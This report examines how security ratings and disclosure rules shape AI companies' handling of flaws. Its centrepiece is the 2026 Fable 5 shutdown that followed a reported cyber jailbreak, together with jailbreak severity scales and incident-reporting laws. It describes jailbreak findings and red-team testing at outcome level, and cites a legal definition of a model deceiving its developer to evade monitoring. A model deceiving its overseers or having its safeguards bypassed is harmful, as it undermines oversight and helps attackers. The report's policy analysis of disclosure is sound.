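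Ratings also give companies little reason to refuse jailbreak reports, since jailbreaks seldom get a CVE and test-based ratings don't count disclosures. A count-based rating gives a company a clearer motive to refuse a report in cases like Guan's, where the flaw is in ordinary software and the company can decide whether to issue a CVE.

Other motives explain most of what companies do. The risk of misuse explains secrecy before a flaw is fixed, but only partly explains permanent secrecy. Cost is a plausible reason for keeping programmes small, though staff time matters more than the rewards. The forum post on safety bounties found that OpenAI's programme had paid for only six reports, and that recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. Its author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Concern about bad press best fits the permanent NDAs,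 and the Delft interviews found the same concern among ordinary manufacturers.

Companies change their disclosure terms under enough pressure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic has an open programme for cyber jailbreaks and a closed one for jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons. They attribute the difference to government pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not to the severity of the risks. Losing access to the market is a much larger threat than a poor rating, but a rating might have a similar effect if large buyers or insurers refused to deal with companies that scored badly. It could push companies towards openness or secrecy, depending on what it rewarded.

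So far, appearing in a count-based ranking hasn't visibly stopped companies from publishing flaws. The CVE counts of n8n and OpenClaw, for example, rose sharply in the update after they entered Coalition's top 30. But outsiders may have found most of those flaws, which would have left the two makers little choice but to disclose them. A better test would be to compare the share of flaws known only to the maker that were published before and after a rater began counting them. Researchers would need the companies' internal records for this.

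## What happened when one reported jailbreak took a model off the market?

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's AI models after learning of a single jailbreak report, and Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. That is a much heavier penalty than a worse risk rating, so if punishing known flaws makes companies secretive, the effect should be easier to see here.

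Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

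Anthropic had acknowledged in its launch documents that these safeguards were imperfect. It reported that a public bug bounty had produced two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts, according to SC Media, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that the US government knew about the planned release and didn't object.

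### From the report to the shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, declined to discuss what it had told the government.

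Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they didn't describe. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s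 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off.

The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

### Two accounts of one finding

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It had seen a report it believed was the basis for the order, and said other companies' models could do the same things. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

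After the controls ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from an earlier generation.

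Officials described the episode as a failure by Anthropic to respond. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it, according to The Hacker News. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

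In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed that other departments hadn't conducted a review, which he said the law didn't require. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell how serious the government thought the jailbreak was. The government may also have had another motive, as The Hacker News cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to the model.

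Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, appears to be the only outside expert who read Amazon's report at the time. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order misguided because the model had only done work that defenders need. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose to show her the report, although she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts called for the government to lift the controls, but the signatories Moussouris describes hadn't read the report.

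On 26 June CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote that the severity of the jailbreak "remains contested". Anthropic's case has since become stronger, because it named the models it tested, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government has offered nothing as specific. But Anthropic also took less than three weeks to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, which somewhat supports the complaint that it could have acted sooner.

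### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale mentioned in the previous section. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

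CNAS had proposed its own four criteria a few days earlier. They overlap heavily with Anthropic's:

| Question about the jailbreak | CJS scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help it unlocks, compared with what attackers can already get? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different requests or tasks does it work for? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
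| Does it keep working through a long conversation or a task with many steps? | No separate criterion | Depth |
| How easily can other people obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Graders using the CJS scale score capability gain first. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, it scores zero and is rated CJS-0 without further grading. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets the minimum level, which graders might raise if, for example, the developer can't block the jailbreak soon.

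Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell at that time, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high for capability gain. A jailbreak that did the same today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. At the other extreme, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

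If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would also get CJS-0. The government might have disputed that rating, but the scale would still have been useful because it would have narrowed the dispute to whether weaker models could do the same work. Both sides could have tested that in a day or two. However, Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the rating matches the position Anthropic had already taken.

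Resilient Cyber objects more broadly that people will doubt a scale maintained by the companies whose models it scores. It would prefer that an independent industry body maintain the scale. It also notes that the criteria leave out what the model is connected to. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. Another weakness is that capability gain depends on competitors' models. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of the better-protected model is rated less severe.

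CNAS would have the government grade reported jailbreaks. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would reproduce each one, try it on other companies' models and decide what to make public. Depending on their assessment, the response could range from a simple repair to cutting off public access. CNAS doesn't say how to combine its criteria into a score.

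Its depth criterion fills a gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. A jailbreak that has to be reinvented for each step is therefore far less useful to an attacker than one that keeps working.

### What was the penalty for?

The severity of the jailbreak doesn't seem to have determined the penalty. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in just six hours, according to CNAS. By the criteria of both scales, that jailbreak is much broader than the narrow one Anthropic described. Yet GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, and CNAS says the government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model before Fable 5.

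One possible reason, which an administration official gave Axios, is that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. A small hole in a very capable model's safeguards could well be more dangerous than a large hole in a weaker model's, but only if it exposes some of the extra capability. Anthropic's tests suggest that this hole didn't expose any.

A company that accepted Anthropic's view of the episode would conclude that even a trivial finding can force its main product off the market. Keeping its own findings quiet wouldn't help much, since Amazon, rather than Anthropic, had disclosed this one. The company could protect itself better by limiting who can test its models, and it might worry most about testers with a direct line to the government.

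The officials' view leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. If Anthropic's offence was dismissing the report, companies should want to receive reports early and act on them visibly. The end of the controls fits this reading. Lutnick withdrew them after an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, so he apparently gave Anthropic credit for what it had changed. Coalition's ranking, by contrast, keeps counting a CVE after the fix.

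### What companies and researchers did next

On 30 June Anthropic opened its programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, with no confidentiality agreement required. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic would probably not have taken these steps if it had decided to avoid bad news.

The timing supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that outside pressure produced the programme, but pressure may not explain its open terms. Before the shutdown, Anthropic already had a policy that let people who found ordinary security flaws publish them on much the same terms, so it may have reused those terms. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any results from the programme.

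Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for testing and give it early access to powerful models. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that a letter from Lutnick records similar commitments. None of these commitments requires Anthropic to inform its customers.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Even though it had faced that restriction, it published a long account of attacks on the models when it released them more widely in July. Four private firms had spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, with access to details of the safeguards that real attackers wouldn't have. The UK institute had reported jailbreaks over several rounds of testing. OpenAI's own automated search had used over 700,000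 GPU hours. The best jailbreak it found worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

The private firms began testing on 3 June, nine days before the order against Anthropic, so OpenAI hadn't planned their work in response to it. OpenAI could still have cut the testing short or left out the results, but it did neither. However, it chose these testers itself and says it dealt with all the private firms' findings before launch, and flaws that are already fixed are the easiest to disclose.

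Independent researchers didn't visibly cut back on jailbreak research either. FAR.AI's ranking of jailbreak costs, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, came out on 29 July and included Fable 5. By early August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave had also cited a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

The episode may have reduced the search for flaws in ordinary software. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked penetration testing and bug bounty work, and the new classifier also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Both companies offer a weaker model instead, and OpenAI gives vetted security researchers fuller access. But a volunteer who checks open-source code for flaws may now get less help because two companies had strong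 reasons to avoid another jailbreak story. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

### Why one case can't settle it

OpenAI's openness with official testers could be a response to Anthropic's trouble, to a presidential order issued the same month, or to neither. The order, signed on 2 June before either model was released, set up a voluntary scheme for showing powerful models to the government in advance. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the scheme.

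Anthropic was also an unusual target. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic had sued. Other developers may have concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic, and so learned little about the risks of a jailbreak report. An export order is also a poor proxy for a rating, because it arrives without warning and ends by negotiation, whereas a company can work out in advance how another CVE will affect its score.

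The visible evidence leans towards openness, but secrecy would be harder to see. A developer that dropped an outside tester in July wouldn't have announced it, and neither would a researcher who withheld a report because it might get a useful model banned. To detect such changes, someone would have to compare how many outsiders each developer gave access to, and how many jailbreaks it published, before and after June 2026. Developers whose models were well below Mythos's level could serve as a comparison group, since they had much less reason to fear the same order.

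## Do AI incident-reporting rules protect or expose the company that reports?

The incident-reporting laws that US states have passed for advanced AI probably would not have required Anthropic to report the Fable 5 jailbreak. Those laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and nobody is known to have been harmed in that case. When a developer does have to file a report, the laws generally keep it from the public but don't prevent it from being used against the company in court.

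### Three state laws with one definition

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reporting duty in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also starts on 1 January 2027, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*.

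All three laws apply to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
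- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

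Only the fourth event can happen without any harm, and it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a red team sets out to make a model deceive its developer and succeeds, the developer therefore doesn't have to report it. That is good for efforts to find flaws, but it lets the developer decide whether to tell anyone else about the result. The Claude Code and Copilot flaws wouldn't have been reportable either, nor would most jailbreaks.

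Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must still publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The summary can leave out individual flaws, and the laws don't expressly require developers to update it when someone finds a jailbreak after release.

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. As with breach-notification laws, a developer that monitors its models less closely will have fewer incidents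 to report.

The fines for hiding an incident are small relative to revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the other two states raise it to $3 million for repeat violations. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face these fines, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. The fine alone gives a company little reason to report an incident if it might lose a large contract by doing so.

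### The European rules

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or migration control, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes draft guidance from September 2025 on how to comply.

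The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules in amendments published on 24 July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

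Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company dealing with the AI Office, but it wouldn't bind a court hearing a victim's claim. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), under the July amendments the AI Office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and receives incident reports about them.

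The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices in general, and its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that it knows an attacker is exploiting, even if nobody has been hurt. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and the response team may do so if the manufacturer doesn't.

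Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €250 million, far more than any of the three states could demand for one unreported incident.

The Cyber Resilience Act is also the only one of these laws that explicitly protects the company that reports. Under Article 17, reporting a flaw doesn't by itself increase the company's liability. The protection is narrow, since anyone harmed by the flaw can still sue over it. The Act covers software that customers install, together with the remote processing it depends on, so it probably covers Claude Code. It may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

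| Rule and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum fine | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
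| Illinois SB 315, reporting from 1 January 2027 | Same | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, high-risk rules postponed | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | Authorities must protect confidential information | Set by member states | None |
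| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice, in force | Serious incident with a leading general-purpose model | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Same | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Code: a report admits no wrongdoing |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting in force | Vulnerability under attack, or severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National response team and ENISA | Limited, since affected users must be told | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Notifying doesn't increase liability |

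### What a rater can see

A rater can't get an incident report filed with any of the three states through a public-records request. Officials can share reports within government, and New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the company. The public gets only an annual summary without names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Few companies train models this large, so if a summary covers only one or two incidents, readers may be able to guess which company was involved.

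A confidential report can't worsen a rating that counts publicly known incidents, but a public announcement of the same incident can. A developer that promptly tells only the state will therefore score better than one that also tells its customers. The Future of Life Institute's index gives credit for reporting incidents to governments, but its experts can give that credit only if they know about the report.

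Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which will give raters more information. The auditor will check whether the company has met its transparency duties, including following its own published safety framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An audit could reveal that a developer skipped tests it had promised, which raters could not learn from a count of flaws.

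The Cyber Resilience Act will affect vulnerability counts more directly. From December 2027, manufacturers must publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix once an update is available, although they can delay this until users have had a chance to install it. Many silent fixes will then be illegal for products sold in the EU. Manufacturers that used to make such fixes could see their scores worsen in a ranking such as Coalition's, even if their software had improved.

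In Polinsky and Shavell's model, compulsory disclosure can lead companies to test less. The Cyber Resilience Act counters this by also requiring manufacturers to test their products regularly. Regulators can check that a company ran some tests, but it's much harder to judge whether it searched for flaws as thoroughly as it would have if publishing them wouldn't hurt it.

### Confidential reports in court

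A public-records exemption applies to the government's copy of a report, but someone who sues the developer can still ask for the developer's copy during discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. None of the three state laws makes incident reports inadmissible as evidence, and all three leave existing legal claims in place. New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits over violations of the reporting law itself, but a victim could still sue the developer for negligence.

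In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if the company's own files show it knew about the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They argue that a company therefore has a reason to leave a jailbreak report unanswered.

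Ignoring a report is a poor defence, however, because the sender also has a copy. A jury might think worse of a company that never replied than of one that investigated and decided the risk was small. The incentive to avoid creating a record is stronger for problems that only the company's staff know about, because there may be no record unless an employee writes one.

Records can also help a company defend itself by showing that it tested its product and fixed the problems it found. To avoid discouraging repairs, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a plaintiff from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. But the rule doesn't cover a memo that warned of the danger before anyone was hurt.

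Companies have also asked courts to protect such candid internal reviews, mostly without success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, refused to protect them. Contrary to the scholars, it predicted that companies would continue routine safety reviews without this protection because they want to avoid injuries and lawsuits.

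It may be right about shipping companies, because injuries to their crews and passengers are easy to trace. People harmed by a flaw in an AI product may never learn which product was involved, so an AI company has less reason to fear lawsuits over such flaws and less to gain from finding them.

### The FTC asks for the records

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, is collecting this kind of record from AI companies. On 30 September 2026, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that had not previously been public. Two weeks later, the FTC demanded documents from both companies. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and CBS News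 also covered them in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to a summary of Curi's report in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Agencies use such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

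The investigation confirms that a company's incident records can reach an agency with the power to sue it. A developer that investigates and documents every incident will have more to hand over than one that keeps few notes. Under SB 53, California officials could also forward an incident report to the federal government, so it might reach the FTC without a subpoena. There is no public sign that this has happened.

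None of these reports describes the FTC using a company's records against it, so we can't yet tell from the investigation whether careful record-keeping gets a company into more trouble. There is also no evidence that either company has changed what its staff write down. The scrutiny concerned incidents that hadn't been public, so keeping them quiet didn't protect the companies from investigation.

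The request for marketing materials suggests that companies can also reduce their risk by making more modest claims about safety. In consumer-protection cases, the FTC often compares what a company told customers with what it knew, much as the SEC did with SolarWinds. More modest claims would narrow any gap between the two without requiring engineers to find or record fewer flaws.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. If those organisations include outside testers, the government may be able to obtain findings that the testers promised to keep confidential.

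### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach a few weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA still collects them through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for most of the system but doesn't see who filed a report.

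A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may phone the reporter for more details. They then remove names and other identifying information from the account. They also return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can use it as proof of having filed. NASA puts many of the anonymous accounts in a public database and alerts the FAA or airlines to urgent hazards.

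People who file reports get two kinds of protection. FAA regulations forbid the agency to use these reports to punish anyone, except when they involve an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have filed the report within ten days and have had no other violation in the previous five years.

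NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, but that total doesn't prove that the protection works. Air traffic has grown, filing has become easier, and nobody knows how many reports pilots would have filed without immunity.

A better comparison is Denmark, which in 2001 introduced a confidential system that protected aviation staff from punishment for mistakes they reported. Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to a 2004 guide on safety reporting by the Global Aviation Information Network. The effect of the protection alone is uncertain, because the law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report. But given the size of the increase, fear of punishment had probably prevented many reports.

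The state AI laws differ from the American aviation reporting system in what gets reported and who receives the reports. NASA, which runs the aviation system, mainly collects near misses and leaves accidents to investigators, while the AI laws mostly require reports once harm has occurred. NASA also can't punish anyone, whereas a developer in Illinois must report directly to the attorney general, who can sue it.

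Aviation-style immunity would also be less valuable to an AI company than to a pilot. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that controllers may have seen it on radar, so immunity removes a real threat. An AI company that finds a flaw in a private test may reasonably expect nobody else to find out, so it would gain little from immunity unless outsiders had a fair chance of discovering the flaw. Outside testing could therefore complement confidential reporting by giving companies more reason to use it.

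### Proposals for AI, and what confidentiality costs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT's work with software flaws. It would accept reports from outsiders all year round, grade their severity by a common standard, and then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the finder publish. It would also release statistics for each model on how many jailbreaks people had found, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

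Secrecy under this plan would be temporary, while the exchange that Nvidia, Cisco and others proposed would have companies report their own incidents in confidence. Eventual disclosure would be more useful to buyers but would give companies less protection. A rater could also base a new rating on the clearinghouse's jailbreak counts, and like other count-based ratings, it would be biased against models that attract many testers.

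Neither plan would keep a report out of court. That would take legislation, and a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure offers a model. It bars courts from admitting a company's incident report as evidence, along with any document written solely to prepare that report. The company's other records remain available to victims who sue, so they lose no evidence that would have existed without the report, and filing it is less risky for the company.

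The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have gone much further. As introduced, it protected a developer from liability for critical harms unless the developer had caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026 and withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

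That description is a little too strong, since reckless developers would have remained liable. But SB 3444 would have protected developers for the accidents themselves, which aviation immunity excludes, and a developer could have qualified without reporting any incidents. The bill would also have weakened liability, and liability gives developers a reason to look for flaws that mostly harm other people.

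The main objection to confidential reporting is that it lets companies hide problems that customers need to know about. One example comes from aviation, where the FAA runs a separate programme that lets airlines, rather than individuals, avoid fines by disclosing and fixing their own violations. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used it to disclose that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then operated another 1,451 flights with those aircraft, with an FAA supervisor's knowledge, according to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. The public found out a year later, after FAA inspectors went to Congress. Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

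Southwest had reported the problem honestly. The programme failed because the airline didn't stop the violation and the official who knew about it didn't make the airline stop. A confidential system for AI would need someone outside both the company and the agency to check that repairs were made, and a date after which the finding became public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan includes such a date, and its figures on repair times would provide part of the check.

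Even with those safeguards, customers would unknowingly keep using a flawed product for weeks or months. That is often acceptable when publishing the flaw would mainly help attackers. It is much harder to defend in cases like the gap in Copilot's audit log, where a hospital that knew about the problem could have checked its records by other means.

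## How can a rating use flaws without punishing those who look for them?

Confidential reporting protects a company by keeping its flaws from buyers. A rater could instead leave the flaws public and change how it scores them. The possible scoring rules would treat makers A and B from the earlier example differently. A has published 54 flaws and has 40 left, while B has published 10 and has 180 left. A good rule should rank A as safer, and it shouldn't leave A worse off for having looked for flaws.

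### Testing every product equally hard

The most direct rule is for the rater to attack every product itself, with the same tools and budget, and score what it finds. Suppose the rater finds a tenth of the flaws that remain in each product. It finds 4 in A's and 18 in B's, which reverses the ranking by published flaws. A also benefits from its earlier search, because the rater would have found 10 if A had fixed none of the flaws it found.

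The result depends on the tester working equally hard on each product. If the tester works twice as hard on A and finds a fifth of its flaws, the score is 8 against 18. A still ranks first, but B seems to have a little over twice as many flaws when it has four and a half times as many. A product with 60 remaining flaws, tested with normal effort, would score 6 and rank as safer than A, which has only 40. A rater can cause this distortion by accident if it adds up the findings of outside researchers, who tend to concentrate on popular products.

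Luck also matters when the numbers are this small. If the tester has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, there is about a one in five chance that it will find fewer flaws in the 60-flaw product than in A's.

A tester could also estimate how hard each maker has looked for flaws by testing the versions from before the repairs. In A's old version, which has all 100 flaws, the tester should find about 10, of which A has already fixed 6. That 60% overlap matches the share of flaws that A found. In B's old version, the tester should find 20, of which B has fixed only 2. The method somewhat overestimates the share each maker found, because everyone tends to find the same easy flaws. It also requires the maker's private list of repairs. But it measures search effort, which a count of published flaws can't do.

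FAR.AI, F5 and Snyk already rate AI models by attacking them. A maker can game such a test by tuning its model to the known attacks or by giving the tester a better-protected version than customers get. According to Catteddu, the Cloud Security Alliance requires the organisations that will run tests for RiskRubric to keep their raw results for audit, get stable scores when they repeat a test, and say when they are rating their own or an affiliate's product. These rules make favouritism easier to catch. They don't set a fixed amount of testing effort for each product, though a shared list of things to measure should narrow the differences.

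### Weighting by severity or by attacks

A rater that still wants to count flaws can give dangerous ones more weight, as Coalition does with its estimates of how likely an attack is. Finding minor flaws then lowers a maker's rating only slightly, but makers are still penalized for finding the serious flaws that customers most need them to find. The weights can also be wrong. At the CVE Program forum in July, Erick Galinkin of Nvidia said that reports written with AI can inflate severity, particularly when a model produces a score without working through the standard criteria. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys pointed out that several weaknesses can be more dangerous together than any of them is alone.

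The rater could instead count only the flaws that attackers have used. A flaw that the maker finds and fixes before attackers use it would not count against the maker, provided its customers install the update. If attackers use one in twenty of the remaining flaws, the count is 2 for A and 9 for B. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued at the forum for a similar approach that puts more emphasis on exploitation and repairs and less on the total number of CVEs.

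Popularity can also distort this count. If A had five times as many customers and suffered five times as many successful attacks, it would score 10 against B's 9, so the rater would have to adjust for the number of users. The evidence also arrives only after someone has been attacked. When a product runs on the maker's own servers, the maker may be the only one able to see an attack, so it could improve its score by monitoring less. None of the ratings compared earlier ranks makers solely by confirmed attacks on their products.

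### Scoring the repair and the notice

A rater could ignore the number of flaws and instead score how long the maker takes to fix a reported flaw and whether it tells customers, in its advisory, which versions are affected and what to do. This rewards prompt, open repairs, but it doesn't encourage anyone to look for flaws. If A and B both take 30 days to fix a flaw, they get the same score, although A has fixed 60 and B only 20.

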